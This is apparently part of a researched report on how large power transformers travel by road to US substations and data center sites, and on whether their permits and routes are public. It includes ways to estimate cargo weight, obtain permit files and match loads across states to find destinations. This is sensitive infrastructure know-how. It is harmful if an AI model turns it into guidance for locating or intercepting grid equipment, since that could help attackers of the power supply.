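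At the substation, the crew slides the transformer onto its pad with jacks and rails. If it arrived on a girder trailer, they first take the trailer apart around it. Crews sometimes leave a transformer near the pad before sliding it on. After the Belgian transformer reached its site in southern Ohio, workers installed some of its parts, and the hauler's crew returned several days later to slide it into place.

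### What an observer could notice

| Stage | How long it lasts | Passer-by | Traffic camera | Satellite image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer at the siding | Two days or more | If the siding is in view | Unlikely | Possible in clear weather |
| Road travel | Hours, or over a week for a long trip | Easily | For seconds or minutes | Only during a daytime trip |
| Parked on the way | Hours, or all day | Easily | If the stop is in view | The best chance during the trip |
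| Temporary bridge | Several hours | Easily | If the bridge is in view | Possible in clear weather |
| Installation on the pad | Hours or days | From outside the fence | Unlikely | Yes, and for years afterward |

At 3 miles per hour, a 117-foot vehicle takes about 27 seconds to pass a person at the roadside. A camera that covers 500 feet of road would have it in view for about 2 minutes and 20 seconds, or 28 seconds if it were moving at 15 miles per hour. Tight turns and low wires would keep it in view longer. But public traffic cameras mostly cover major roads, which the tall Greene County loads avoided.

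The larger Greene County vehicle would be about 145 pixels long and 16 wide in a satellite image with one-foot pixels. With ten-foot pixels, it would be about 15 by 2 and hard to tell from a line of ordinary trucks. The image would also have to be taken on a clear day, during the right few hours.

Night travel can make a long move easier to photograph from above, because the load stands still in daylight. *520-ton oversize load slowly makes its way through state* (2014), from Arizona's transportation department (ADOT), describes a vehicle 305 feet long and 20 feet wide that could travel only at night. It entered Arizona on March 18 and was still on its way to Yuma on March 27, so it was parked during the day for more than a week. ADOT's *1.8 million-pound oversize load set to move through Arizona* (2015) describes another transformer that was to travel by day, park overnight and cross a corner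 of the state in two days.

People on the ground can learn much more than an image shows. In Sunbury, Berg guessed that the load was a transformer because a utility was building a substation nearby, and one of the utility's supervisors confirmed it. Residents can also follow a load for hours. In September 2026, a vehicle more than 200 feet long moved slowly through Delmont, Pennsylvania, carrying over 380 tons of equipment to a power plant and data center project near Homer City. A couple told a reporter that they had tracked it for much of the day, according to WPXI's *Onlookers gather in Delmont to watch first massive superload truck pass through* (2026), and the station showed the vehicle live. More than 50 trucks were due on the same route by January 2027. The station did not say whether any would carry a transformer, and a new power plant also needs turbines and generators that weigh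 hundreds of tons.

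## Which permits does a road move need, and what must the carrier disclose?

A hauler needs permission from every authority whose roads the transformer will use. Federal law limits weight on Interstate highways, the states grant exceptions, and counties, cities and toll-road operators can require their own permits. To get these permits, the hauler has to tell officials how much the load weighs, how much weight each axle will carry and which roads the load will take.

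### The federal limit and the states' exceptions

Under section 127 of title 23 of the U.S. Code, a state loses half its federal money from one highway program if it keeps ordinary 80,000-pound trucks off its Interstates. With a few exceptions, it also may not allow trucks over 80,000 pounds on them. The same section limits a single axle to 20,000 pounds and a pair of axles to 34,000.

One exception covers nondivisible loads, which crews cannot easily dismantle or divide. If such a load has a special permit under state law, a federal regulation reproduced by FindLaw lets the state disregard the axle limits, the total limit and the bridge formula. Federal law therefore sets no maximum weight for a transformer on the road. In January 2014, state officials reported that the heaviest vehicle they had ever permitted weighed 1.7 million pounds in Pennsylvania, 1 million in West Virginia and 685,314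 in Arkansas, according to *Raw Survey Results*, an appendix to a National Academies study of very heavy loads.

*Truck Size and Weight, Route Designations*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (the eCFR), defines a nondivisible load. A load over the length or weight limit qualifies if splitting it would make it unusable for its intended purpose, destroy its value, or take more than eight workhours with suitable equipment. The applicant has to prove the number of hours. A transformer's core and windings qualify easily, because a crew that separated them would have to dry and test them again.

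The oil is a harder case because a crew can drain it. The Specialized Carriers & Rigging Association, a trade group for heavy haulers, asked the Federal Highway Administration to clarify the definition, and Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the inquiry specifically covered transformers containing fluid. Several states had been applying only the eight-hour test, mostly to cranes with removable counterweights. The association's *2018 Advocacy Victory* quotes the agency's April 2018 reply, which says that meeting any one of the three tests is enough. A hauler shipping a smaller transformer with its oil inside can argue that draining it would harm the unit, even if the job takes less than eight hours.

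According to the Federal Highway Administration, the federal definition applies only on Interstates and the roads that give reasonable access to them. On other roads, states can use their own definitions. In the 2014 survey, Pennsylvania followed the federal guideline, while Arkansas expected haulers to reduce every load as much as practical.

### One transformer, different rules

Each state sets its own definition of a superload, which Texas calls a "superheavy" load. The limit listed for Texas is from *General Single-Trip*, a Texas Department of Motor Vehicles page, and Ohio's is from *We Navigate Understanding Superload Requirements on I-80*, by the hauler Freedom Heavy Haul. The other four states reported theirs in the 2014 survey and may have changed them since. The last two columns classify two example vehicles by weight alone.

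| State | Weight limit (pounds) | Size limit | Date | 160,000-pound vehicle | 220,000-pound vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 254,300 | None given | 2026 | Routine | Routine if its axles span at least 95 feet |
| Pennsylvania | 201,000 | 16 feet wide or 160 feet long | 2014 | Routine | Superload |
| Arkansas | 180,000 | None given | 2014 | Routine | Superload |
| Vermont | 150,000 | None given | 2014 | Superload | Superload |
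| Ohio | 120,000 | 14 feet wide or 14 feet 6 inches high | Undated | Superload | Superload |
| West Virginia | 120,000 | None given | 2014 | Superload | Superload |

The two example weights are realistic for data center equipment. An 84 MVA transformer like Edsall's weighs 130,000 pounds at the low estimate. If it made up the same share of the total weight as the transformers in the Ohio moves, the loaded vehicle would weigh about 210,000 to 228,000 pounds. By the same method, the loaded vehicle for one of the 56 MVA units at the Indiana substation could weigh about 160,000 pounds. Both are low estimates. If the 84 MVA unit weighed 120 tons, its loaded vehicle would weigh more than 380,000 pounds and would be a superload in all six states, as would the vehicle for a 125-ton, 200 MVA transformer.

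*Anatomy of Multi-State OSOW Moves*, a chapter of a National Academies study from the mid-2010s, follows a real oversize/overweight (OSOW) load through seven states, from Houston to the Canadian border. The cargo weighed 105,000 pounds and the loaded vehicle 218,000. It was 15 feet 3 inches wide, 17 feet 4 inches high and almost 143 feet long.

| State | Miles | State permit fee | Superload? | City and county permits | Utilities and local bodies notified | Police escorts | Route survey? |
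|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 791 | $471 | No | 1 | 5 | 2 | Yes |
| Oklahoma | 75 | $1,362 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Kansas | 185 | $50 | Yes | 0 | 13 | 1 | No |
| Colorado | 304 | $410 | Yes | 3 | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| Wyoming | 436 | $1,484 | No | 1 | 16 | 0 | No |
| Nebraska | 1 | $25 | No | 0 | 0 | 2 | No |
| Montana | 575 | $574 | Yes | 1 | 10 | 0 | No |

The superload label matters because most states do not require a route survey, bridge analysis or district review for a routine load. The same transformer can therefore generate much more paperwork in one state than in the next. Permit counts are also hard to compare because states define superloads differently. As of 2014, West Virginia issued about 35,000 superload permits a year and Pennsylvania about 1,500, and part of that difference must come from West Virginia's much lower weight limit.

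### From the first drawing to the travel window

The paperwork starts with choosing a trailer. The hauler does this before bidding for the job, based on the transformer's weight and dimensions, because the number and spacing of the axles determine which roads the load can use. On the trip from Houston, the hauler used 13 axles to stay below Oklahoma's limit of 20,000 pounds per axle. In Texas, a vehicle over 200,000 pounds also needs a certificate of weight from the shipper, and a superheavy load needs a diagram of how it sits on the trailer.

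The hauler then proposes a route and checks it for low bridges and construction. Oklahoma publishes a list of such obstacles. The August 28 edition, carried in Oklahoma State University's *Restriction List* (2026), gives the clearance along the entire Turner Turnpike as 14 feet. Avoiding obstacles can require long detours. The load from Houston traveled almost 2,370 miles, compared with about 1,920 for an unrestricted route, and crossed into Nebraska for one mile to get around an overpass in Wyoming.

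A route survey is a check of the whole route for low wires, tight turns and other obstacles. Texas requires a route inspection certificate for a load more than 20 feet wide, 18 feet 11 inches high or 125 feet long. The smaller Greene County load, at 19 feet high, would have been just over the height threshold. The applicant must report in writing whether the load can get through safely and propose a detour around any section where it cannot, according to J. J. Keller's *Oversize and overweight movements Texas*.

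In Texas, the Department of Motor Vehicles and bridge engineers at the Department of Transportation (TxDOT) next review a printed list of every bridge on a superheavy route, according to TxDOT's *Superheavy Loads*. They may need to calculate stresses for only some of the bridges. On those, the stress may reach at most 75 percent of the level that would permanently deform a steel member, or 75 percent of a concrete member's ultimate capacity. TxDOT's *Oversize Permits* explains that engineers must assume another truck may be beside a routine load on a bridge. The state can require the vehicle carrying a superheavy load to straddle two or more lanes, which keeps other trucks away and spreads the weight better, so a bridge can sometimes carry a heavier load than the routine calculation would allow.

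Ohio can require a special engineering review if the normal analysis of an application shows possible damage to a road or bridge, or an unusual hazard, according to J. J. Keller's *Oversize and overweight movements Ohio*. State engineers may also depend on counties for information. In Oregon, for example, Tillamook County gives the state's permit unit a list of its critical bridges.

For some Texas permits, district offices of the state transportation department must also judge whether the route is suitable. The hauler contacts utilities about low wires and railroads about level crossings. The trip from Houston required notices to 49 utilities and local bodies, and 12 utilities had to help on the day, for example by lifting wires.

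The hauler usually applies for city and county permits after the state approves the main route. In Ohio, the state transportation director handles permits for state highways and local authorities handle those for their own roads, under the Ohio Revised Code's *Written permits for oversized vehicles* (2013). The Ohio Turnpike has a separate permit, and its engineers review each application. OpenEI, an online energy encyclopedia, reports that haulers must apply at least two business days ahead for vehicles over 120,000 pounds. A short trip in Ohio could therefore involve the state, the turnpike, a county and a city.

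Whether a load needs escorts depends mainly on its width. In the National Academies study, loads generally needed civilian escorts from 12 feet wide and often police escorts from 16 feet. Local rules can be stricter than the state's. Liberal, Kansas, required a police escort for the load from Houston, but not a permit.

Once everyone has agreed, the permit gives the load a limited time to travel. In Texas a single-trip permit lasts five days, which is not long for a slow vehicle. The load from Houston took 13 days to reach Canada, including two in Gillette, Wyoming, after a breakdown. It would have lost those two days anyway, because Montana did not allow such loads to travel on weekends. If a permit expires on the way, the hauler has to extend it or apply again.

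### How long it takes and what it costs

Texas asks carriers to apply for superheavy permits six to eight weeks ahead unless the route is already approved, according to TxDMV's *Superheavy Single-Trip Permits*. Oklahoma is much faster for some loads, giving an outside reviewer, Grossman & Keith, three to five business days to find a safe route. A data center campus may receive several identical transformers from the same siding. Under Texas's exemption for approved routes, only the first would need the full review, so an observer could get weeks of warning before the first delivery but very little before the rest.

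Permit fees are trivial next to the price of a transformer, which costs millions of dollars. A superheavy permit in Texas costs $935 when a state-approved private engineer analyzes the bridges: $60 for the permit, $375 for highway maintenance and $500 for vehicle supervision. The supervision fee falls to $35 for each identical load ordered within 30 days of the last. Seven transformers for a 1,000-megawatt campus would cost $3,755 in state fees if the hauler ordered the permits close together. Ohio charges $145 plus 4 cents per ton-mile above 120,000 pounds, according to the permit agency WCS Permits & Pilot Cars. The smaller Greene County load, at 416,276 pounds, would have cost about $192 for its eight-mile trip if the whole route had been on state highways.

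The other costs are much larger. The National Academies study estimated that an oversize or overweight truck costs at least 4.5 times as much per mile as an ordinary one, including specialized equipment, more expensive drivers, extra fuel and escorts. A hauler might well choose a different route or trailer to avoid police escorts and delays, but none would avoid a permit to save the fee.

### Attempts to change the rules in 2026

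States have done little to coordinate their superload permits. In the 2014 survey, Pennsylvania and Arkansas said they did not work with neighboring states to make them uniform, while West Virginia and Vermont said they sometimes did. West Virginia, for example, generally kept oversize superloads off the road at night but tried to make exceptions if the next state required night travel.

A Colorado bill would have changed the state's permit process and used permit fees for freight projects, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Oversize Overweight Permitting* (2026). FastDemocracy recorded that a House committee postponed the bill indefinitely on March 17. In August, Texas proposed adding its five-day permits to its rules, along with five-day extensions for delayed loads. The extensions would help a hauler whose transformer reached the siding late, but the agency was already granting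 them in practice.

Two federal measures also have little direct effect on a transformer's trip. The BUILD America 250 Act, a highway funding bill, kept the 80,000-pound limit as introduced, Bulk Transporter reported in *Dry bulk axle variance makes new $580B highway bill*. A House committee later approved amendments to raise federal weight limits, including a pilot program for 91,000-pound six-axle trucks. A vehicle carrying a large transformer is far heavier than that, so it would still need a special permit. The other measure, BAAJA, which President Trump signed in late 2026, aims to speed up federal permits for infrastructure projects (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *BAAJA is law*). It could bring construction forward at some sites, but the hauler would still have to apply to state and local authorities for road permits.

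### What the application names

Texas law sets out what a hauler must disclose. The list below combines the statute, *Sec. 623.074. Application* of the Texas Transportation Code, with the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' rule, *Oversize and Overweight Vehicles and Loads* (2026), and the department's instructions to applicants.

| Information | Does Texas require it? |
|---|---|
| Hauler's name, address and federal registration number | Yes, though some applicants need no registration number |
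| Contact person's name, telephone number and email address | Yes |
| Truck's year, make and license plate | Yes |
| Total weight, width, height, length and overhang | Yes |
| Number of axles, their spacing and the weight on each | Yes, for overweight loads |
| Number and size of tires | Yes, for overweight loads |
| Kind of commodity | Yes |
| Each highway on the route | Yes, for a single trip |
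| Shipper's certificate of weight | Above 200,000 pounds |
| Loading diagram | For superheavy loads |
| Owner or buyer of the cargo | Not on the list |
| Street addresses of origin and destination | Not on the list |

The application therefore identifies the cargo, but the statute requires only the "kind of commodity," so "electrical equipment" might satisfy it as well as "transformer" would. Using the axle weights, someone who recognized the trailer model from its axles could look up its empty weight, subtract that and the weight of the trucks from the total, and estimate the transformer's weight much more closely than the 57 to 62 percent rule allows.

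The permit file is less likely to identify the buyer. The applicant is normally the hauler, and nothing on the list requires it to name the company that will use the transformer. The shipper's certificate probably names another party in the chain, but that could be the manufacturer or a freight forwarder. A data center operator that bought its transformers through a utility or contractor might not appear in the file.

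A single-trip permit in Texas is valid only from "a specific point of origin to a specific destination," but neither the statute nor the rule's list of required information asks for a street address. The destination could be a substation's address or the junction where the load leaves the state highway. A junction would narrow the search for the transformer's final location considerably in a rural area with one construction site, but much less in a suburb with many data centers. A different Texas permit, for one region of the state, does require the cargo's loading and delivery locations (*43 Tex. Admin. Code § 28.104*).

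On a trip through several states, most of the permits would reveal even less. Nebraska's permit for the load from Houston covered one mile between two stretches of Wyoming. Someone with only that permit would know the load's size and weight but could not tell from the route that it was going to Canada. To follow a transformer from a distant port, an observer would need the permits from every state on the route and have to match them by weight, dimensions, hauler and date.

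A state permit is also least reliable for the last few miles. Oklahoma's permits list local and county roads, but the state warns haulers that these are only suggestions and tells them to ask local authorities which roads are safe, so the load may take a different route. A county or city permit is likely to be more precise because it covers the roads nearest the site. For a trip like the ones in Greene County, which avoided the main highways and covered only about eight miles, the local file may be the only one that shows the transformer's route to the substation.

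## Are the permits and routes open to the public?

Permits and routes are partly open to the public, depending on the state. Some transportation agencies announce a route before the transformer moves. Others release the permit file to anyone who asks, though often only after the trip. A few governments have put permits online, but most of the search tools help only people who already know which truck they are looking for.

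### Announcements before a move

Public notices of transformer moves in Maryland vary in detail. In June 2019, *BGE transformer to roll through Harford County Monday night* (2019) listed the roads a Baltimore Gas and Electric transformer would take from an industrial park in Belcamp, leaving at 10 p.m., to the utility's substation in Fallston. In August 2025, the state gave the roads and hours for a 565,000-pound transformer traveling overnight from the Port of Baltimore to the Pennsylvania line, according to *Transport of massive transformer to impact Baltimore traffic overnight* (2025). That notice named neither the owner nor the final destination, so tracing the transformer further would have required information from Pennsylvania.

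A year later the state released much less information. On Saturday, August 29, 2026, it announced that a 560,500-pound transformer would move through Baltimore and Harford counties on Monday night, but officials gave no route or arrival time (Clark, 2026, *560,500-pound transformer could slow Harford County traffic Monday*). *Maryland traffic faces oversized double whammy* (Clark, 2026) listed the highways and hours for another oversized load that weekend, part of a metal sculpture. Security may explain the difference, but neither article gives a reason. Three transformer notices in seven years are too few to show that Maryland has changed its policy.

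The 560,500 pounds in the 2026 notice could be the weight of the whole loaded vehicle or of the transformer alone. If it was the whole vehicle, the transformer's share of the total weight in the Ohio moves suggests a transformer of about 320,000 to 350,000 pounds. If it was the transformer alone, the loaded vehicle probably weighed more than 900,000 pounds.

Ohio has published more about its largest loads. The Ohio Department of Transportation's *Last of four extra-large super loads to move to central Ohio* lists the daily route and overnight stops of a 916,000-pound piece of equipment bound for Intel's chip plant.

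Federal permit rules do not require any of this. Agencies mostly announce moves that will disrupt traffic, and they could not issue a press release for every heavy load. West Virginia, for example, issues 35,000 superload permits a year, or almost 100 a day. An 84 MVA transformer that travels a few miles at night may get no announcement at all.

### Asking for the permit file

State public-records laws cover permit files but not private railroads' clearance files. In Ohio, the file for a load over 120,000 pounds contains the application and permit and, where they exist, the bridge analysis, the shipper's certificate, invoices and special notes, according to Ohio DOT's *Superload Special Hauling Permit Files*. The invoices are worth requesting because they may name a company missing from the permit. Ohio's public-records law generally lets people request records without giving a name or a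 reason. A regulation published by the Iowa Legislature (2022) also opens the state transportation department's records to the public unless another law or rule prevents it.

Oklahoma has a more restrictive form for permit records. The Oklahoma Department of Transportation's *Records Request and Consent to Release* asks people who want someone else's record to explain why they can have it without that party's consent. The listed reasons are government work, legal proceedings and insurance, plus a blank line marked "Other" that a journalist or neighbor could try. The form also asks for the company's name and the permit number, which an outsider may not know. It refers to "driver records," so the department may have adapted it from a form for driving histories, where privacy matters more.

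Someone who wanted the route of Maryland's August 2026 transformer could file a Public Information Act request with the Maryland State Highway Administration, which has a page for such requests. The request would describe the load by its weight, date and counties, and ask for the permit, the approved route and any bridge analysis. A permit number should not be necessary if the description is specific enough. In Washington State, for instance, the Washington Administrative Code requires the requester's contact details and a description that lets the transportation department find the records. Staff would then search for the file, remove anything exempt and release the rest. The requester would have to ask the county or city separately for its permit covering the last few miles.

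Timing is the main problem. Maryland law gives an agency up to 30 days to grant or deny a request, and the state announced the 2026 move only two days ahead. Other states are no more likely to answer in time:

- Wisconsin's transportation department, WisDOT, acknowledges emailed requests within one business day, but that is only a receipt. It generally does not charge for removing confidential information or for copies of existing electronic records.
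- Iowa's department fills a request as soon as it can and gives an estimate if there will be a wait, according to a newer version of its rules from the Iowa Legislature (2025).
- In Texas, an agency that wants to withhold records generally has 10 business days to ask the attorney general for a ruling, and the attorney general then has 45. Together that is 11 weeks, while a single-trip permit lasts five days.

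A records request is therefore better for reconstructing a move than for predicting one, with two exceptions. Texas carriers apply for superheavy permits weeks ahead, so someone who regularly requested pending applications might sometimes learn of a transformer before it moved. And if a campus receives seven transformers over several months, the file for the first could reveal the destination of the rest.

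A request can also cover many loads. Shular (2025) asked Vermont for a spreadsheet showing how many oversize and overweight permits each carrier received in 2024. Those counts would identify the busiest haulers but not their cargo. A request for every permit above, say, 200,000 pounds, with the date, commodity and route, would be more useful for finding substations.

### What an agency can withhold

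Texas law exempts trade secrets from disclosure if the company shows with specific facts that the information qualifies. A hauler could argue that a competitor would benefit from its loading diagram, its prices or a route study that took weeks to prepare. The argument is much weaker for the route itself, at least after the trip, because anyone along the road could have seen the load pass.

Another Texas law protects from disclosure the technical details of particular weaknesses that would expose critical infrastructure to terrorism. A calculation showing how close a bridge is to failure fits that description better than a list of highways does. An agency might also withhold a security plan that gives the number and positions of police escorts. In either case, it could remove those pages and release the rest of the permit.

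Federal law gives stronger protection to "critical electric infrastructure information," but the U.S. Code defines it narrowly. The information must relate to an existing or proposed part of the bulk-power system (essentially the high-voltage grid and the power stations that keep it reliable) whose loss would harm national security, the economy, or public health or safety. A federal agency must have produced or received it, and either the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate transmission, or the Secretary of Energy must have designated it for protection. States and local governments may not release designated information under their own public-records laws. A designation lasts up to five years and is renewable.

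An ordinary road permit does not meet this definition because the hauler sends the route to a state office, no federal agency receives it, and neither the Commission nor the Secretary designates it. A state cannot make the designation itself. A transformer that serves one data center may not belong to the bulk-power system, which excludes local distribution equipment. The Department of Energy's rule, reproduced by FindLaw, covers people who give such information to the department or receive it from them. Under the Commission's regulations, its older category of protected energy information also excludes information that simply gives the general location of infrastructure.

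The federal law could still affect a state in an unusual case. If the Department of Energy designated a plan for moving an emergency spare and shared it with the state police, the state could not release that plan. It is less clear whether the state would also have to withhold its own permit for the same trip, because the law protects "information" rather than particular documents. The permit should probably stay open, since the state got the route from the hauler, but a cautious official might still refuse to release it.

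Another section of the U.S. Code protects information about critical infrastructure that companies voluntarily give the federal government with a written statement invoking the protection. It does not cover permit applications either, because haulers are required to file them and they go to the state. The law also leaves states free to use information they obtain independently.

### Online permit searches

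North Carolina has a public search page, NCDOT's *NC Oversize/Overweight Permits*, but users can't browse it for transformers. A search requires a permit number, the last five digits of a vehicle identification number, a license plate or part of a mobile home's serial number. Someone who clearly photographed the truck's plate from the roadside could run a search and, if the result includes the route, learn where the load was going.

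New York City publishes one row for each permit in NYC Open Data's *Over Dimensional Vehicle Permits (ODVP)* (2018). This is a much better model, though it covers only one city and, according to its catalog entry, was last updated in July 2022. Texas once let anyone list active permits by county through *Weight Tolerance (2060/1547) Permits Issued by County*, a page archived in 2009, but those permits were for trucks slightly over the normal weight limits, so the list would not have included a transformer. Nationally, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Truck Size and Weight Enforcement Data* gives only the number of permits each state issued.

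Some states already link their permits to digital maps for their own staff, so technology is not the obstacle to publishing them. Making the maps public would expand what outsiders could learn about transformer moves more than any other single change, and it would also raise the most serious security concerns.

### The case for secrecy

In April 2013, attackers shot and damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California. In December 2022, gunfire attacks on two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut power to about 45,000 customers. According to slides from ARPA-E (2026), a U.S. government energy research agency, large transformers are often in isolated and unprotected places. Replacing one is slow, and utilities told the GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, that a large transformer can cost as much as $10 million, plus hundreds of thousands of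 dollars to move, and that some utilities cannot afford spares.

Some transformer routes are public. Maryland published the complete route to a named substation in 2019, and Ohio officials have repeatedly told drivers which roads a transformer will take. According to the Department of Energy's 2024 report, transformer locations and transport routes stay private for national security reasons. That would be wrong about transformer moves in general, but the passage is about replacement units, for which the argument is strong. An attacker who knew where a utility stored its spare could destroy both the spare and the transformer in service, and an attack on a spare in transit could prolong a blackout.

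Keeping the route secret protects much less when the transformer is going to a new substation. The transformer is not supplying anyone yet, so destroying it on the road would delay the project but not cut anyone's power. Secrecy protects the transformer for the few hours or days of the trip but does little to hide the finished site.

A complete database is more worrying than a single notice. An attacker who had the date, weight and destination of every delivery could compare hundreds of sites and choose those with the largest or fewest transformers. Much of that information is already available, but collecting it takes work. A state could reduce the risk by publishing permits only after the move and leaving out those for replacement units.

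### The case for disclosure

The most immediate reason to publish a route is road safety. In its notices, Maryland tells drivers to slow down and never to drive between the load and its escorts. Without a route, Clark could only advise everyone in Harford County to prepare for delays on Monday night, though most of them could have ignored the warning if they'd had a list of roads.

Ambulance and fire crews also need to know which roads will be blocked, but this is a weaker argument for telling the public because the hauler or the police can give dispatchers the route in confidence. Local accountability requires public records, since residents pay for the roads and live with the closures, but residents usually don't need the records before the trip. A permit released a month later would still let them check whether the state analyzed the bridges and whether the hauler followed the conditions.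 It could also help someone looking for new substations, especially if the site was not yet operating.

### The megaload disputes

The best-documented fight over permits for such loads involved oil equipment. Around 2010, ExxonMobil's Canadian affiliate, Imperial Oil, planned to truck about 200 refinery modules from the port at Lewiston, Idaho, through Montana to an oil sands project in Alberta. The route followed U.S. Highway 12, a narrow, scenic mountain road. ConocoPhillips wanted to send four loads the same way to its refinery in Billings, Montana. Residents and environmental groups objected to these "megaloads" and began collecting records.

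Three articles in The Spokesman-Review, a Spokane newspaper, describe how some of the records became public: *ISP escorts for Exxon Highway 12 mega-loads were approved in 2009*, *Megaload report shows plan for 'high-load corridor'* and Russell's *Laughy*, an account of a resident's testimony. Other records appear in *Hearing Officer's Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Recommendations for Order* (McKee, 2011), the decision of the retired judge who heard the case.

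| Record | What it contained | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| State police memo, June 2009 | More than 150 loads, each 150 feet long and 24 feet wide, from Lewiston to Canada | Found in state records |
| Hauler's route study, 2009 | A plan for a "high-load corridor" from Lewiston to Alberta | Records request by the opponents' lawyer |
| State rule on traffic delays | A limit of 10 minutes, although officials had promised 15 | A resident looked it up |
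| Permit for a test load, 2011 | Gross weight of 508,804 pounds, including the truck pushing it | Hearing exhibit |
| Traffic plan | 675 emergency turnouts and eight emergency plans | Hearing exhibit |

The police memo is the most useful example for anyone looking for transformers. It was a request to state officials to let ExxonMobil pay police escorts' overtime, and it described the project a year before the first public meetings. The lawyer's request also turned up the route study in the files of a district maintenance engineer. For a transformer, the equivalent records would be police overtime agreements, road-closure orders and a county engineer's correspondence with the hauler.

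Linwood Laughy, an opponent who lived along the highway, filed records requests and also measured turnouts and studied the curves. He concluded that the loads could not keep traffic delays within the promised 15 minutes.

A district judge overturned ConocoPhillips's permits in August 2010, but Idaho's Supreme Court threw out that ruling in November because the opponents had not first used the transportation department's appeal process. By then the opponents had asked the department for a formal hearing on Imperial's loads, hoping to end what they called its behind-the-scenes dealings with the company, according to The Columbian's *Opponents of mega-loads seek hearing* (2010). The department issued the test permit in February 2011 and opened the case the same day. The hearing lasted nine days.

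Much of the case concerned ambulances. The test load filled the whole road, and a hospital doctor from Orofino testified that any delay during the first hour after a serious injury would be unacceptable. McKee disagreed, largely because the opponents had no figures on how many life-threatening emergencies happened at night, when the loads would travel. The convoy would also have its own ambulance and police with radios, and the doctor did not criticize the traffic plan. McKee decided in ExxonMobil's favor and later refused to reconsider, as KGVO reported in *Officer Denies Motion To Rehear Megaloads Case*.

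ExxonMobil still changed its plans. Advocates for the West's *Mega-loads on Highway 12* says that only one of the company's 207 loads used the highway and that the company had to cut the others in half and send them by other roads. The group represented the opponents, so it had a reason to claim the credit. But ExxonMobil was already cutting 33 modules in half during the hearing, even as a state official testified that reducing the loads further was impractical. That cast doubt on whether the loads were nondivisible. This argument would be much harder to make against a transformer, because its core and windings have to stay together.

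Opponents kept watching the loads on the other routes. The blog Saying No to Goliath collected reports of incidents in Montana and Idaho, including a November 2011 collision near Viola, Idaho, that injured two people. It also pointed out that Montana law limited traffic delays to 10 minutes, but the turnouts proposed to meet this limit did not yet exist between Augusta and Choteau.

According to Northwest News Network's *Megaloads opponents count on federal hurdles to halt trucks* (2013), a federal judge prompted the Forest Service to intervene over Highway 12 that year. The agency told Idaho that, until it understood the effect on the river corridor, it could not authorize trucks so large that they stopped traffic and required crews to remove vegetation. Most transformer routes do not cross protected federal land, so opponents of those routes would have to rely on state and local records.

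## What have published moves revealed about their destinations?

Public notices of transformer moves often give the exact site but seldom give the reason it needs the transformer. The table lists nine American moves from October 2024 to November 2026. Eight carried transformers, and the ninth carried unidentified equipment to a power station and data center campus at Homer City, Pennsylvania. Each known destination appears only once, so a site with many deliveries does not dominate the counts.

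| Date | Gross vehicle weight (pounds) | Origin | Stated destination | Named owner | Days of warning | New or existing site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct. 20, 2024 | 752,216 | Trader's World, near Monroe, Ohio | Substation on Butterworth Road, Warren County | None | Under 7 | Not stated |
| Feb. 21, 2025 | 629,436 | Rail site near Trader's World | Todhunter Road, Butler County, Ohio | Duke Energy | At least 1 | Not stated |
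| June 2025 | 595,000 | Rail site, Fairborn, Ohio | AES substation on Dayton Xenia Road | AES | Under 7 | Not stated |
| Aug. 2025 | 565,000 | Port of Baltimore | Pennsylvania line | None | Unknown | Not stated |
| By March 2026 | Not given (transformer: 302,000) | Alabama | Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant, Maryland | Constellation | None | Existing |
| Aug. 17, 2026 | Not given (transformer: at least 500,000) | South Korea | Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania | Constellation | Year only | Existing, restarting |
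| Aug. 31, 2026 | 560,500, or the transformer alone | Not given | Not given (Baltimore and Harford counties, Maryland) | None | 2 | Not stated |
| Sept. 16–17, 2026 | Over 760,000 | River dock, Schenley, Pennsylvania | Homer City power plant | Homer City Generation | At least 14 | New plant on an old site |
| Nov. 4, 2026 | 523,000 | River dock near Manchester, Ohio | Site on US 68 near the Clinton–Brown county line | None | 2 | Not stated |

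### Utility substations in southwest Ohio

In October 2024, the Ohio Department of Transportation published every turn a transformer would take from Trader's World, a flea market beside Interstate 75, to a substation on Butterworth Road. The release, printed in The Highland County Press as *Super load to create major traffic impacts in Warren County area*, does not name the owner. If the transformer made up 57 to 62 percent of the total weight, as is usual in Ohio moves, it weighed about 215 to 233 tons, far more than the 125 tons estimated for a 200 MVA data center unit.

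Four months later, a Duke Energy transformer began its trip by road from almost the same place. The hauler had already postponed the trip once, after snow and ice delayed the work. WHIO (2025) named the owner and reported the route and the destination, Todhunter Road, both of which came from the Warren County engineer's office. The nearby starting point makes Duke an obvious guess for the owner of the Butterworth Road substation too, but any shipper might use the same rail site.

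Names in such reports can be unreliable. WHIO (2025) quoted the Duke crew's leader as saying the transformer was going to "TopCoder substation," almost certainly a mishearing of Todhunter. A program collecting substation names from local news would have recorded a nonexistent substation.

The AES notice was the most precise of the three. WHIO (2025) listed each road from the Fairborn rail site to the company's substation and named the hauler, Piqua Steel. A load with the same gross weight and length had made the same trip around the start of April, when WHIO described it as the county's second superload in two weeks. The matching weight and length suggest that the two transformers were of the same design.

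Several deliveries in one year suggest a new or growing substation, because a utility that had lost one transformer would normally need only one replacement. But the notices don't show why the transformers were needed. A data center, a factory, a growing suburb or a program to replace old equipment could all produce the same series of loads. An observer would need the utility's plans for the substation to tell which it was.

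### A transformer bound for US 68

On Monday, November 2, 2026, the Ohio Department of Transportation announced that a transformer would leave a dock near Manchester at 9 a.m. that Wednesday. The loaded vehicle weighed 523,000 pounds and was 230 feet long and 18 feet 6 inches high. J News Network reported that the transformer was going to a site on US 68 near the line between Clinton and Brown counties. The announcement did not identify the owner, the purpose or the type of site.

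The destination is about 40 miles from Manchester in a straight line, but the route was 127 miles long. The load was to go east on US 52 to Portsmouth, north on US 23 to Piketon, back west on Ohio 32 and then north on US 68. Several superloads had used the first part of this route in 2024, and The Trucker's *Ohio prepares for numerous ‘super loads’* gives their destinations as New Albany and Hebron, in central Ohio. Someone who saw the transformer on US 23 and relied on that history would have looked for its destination in the wrong part of the state.

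In 2024, the Ohio Department of Transportation's *First of four extra-large "super loads" to move to central Ohio* identified both Intel and the equipment it was receiving through the Adams County dock. The department therefore has no blanket rule against naming a customer, but it gave no reason in its 2026 announcement for leaving this one out.

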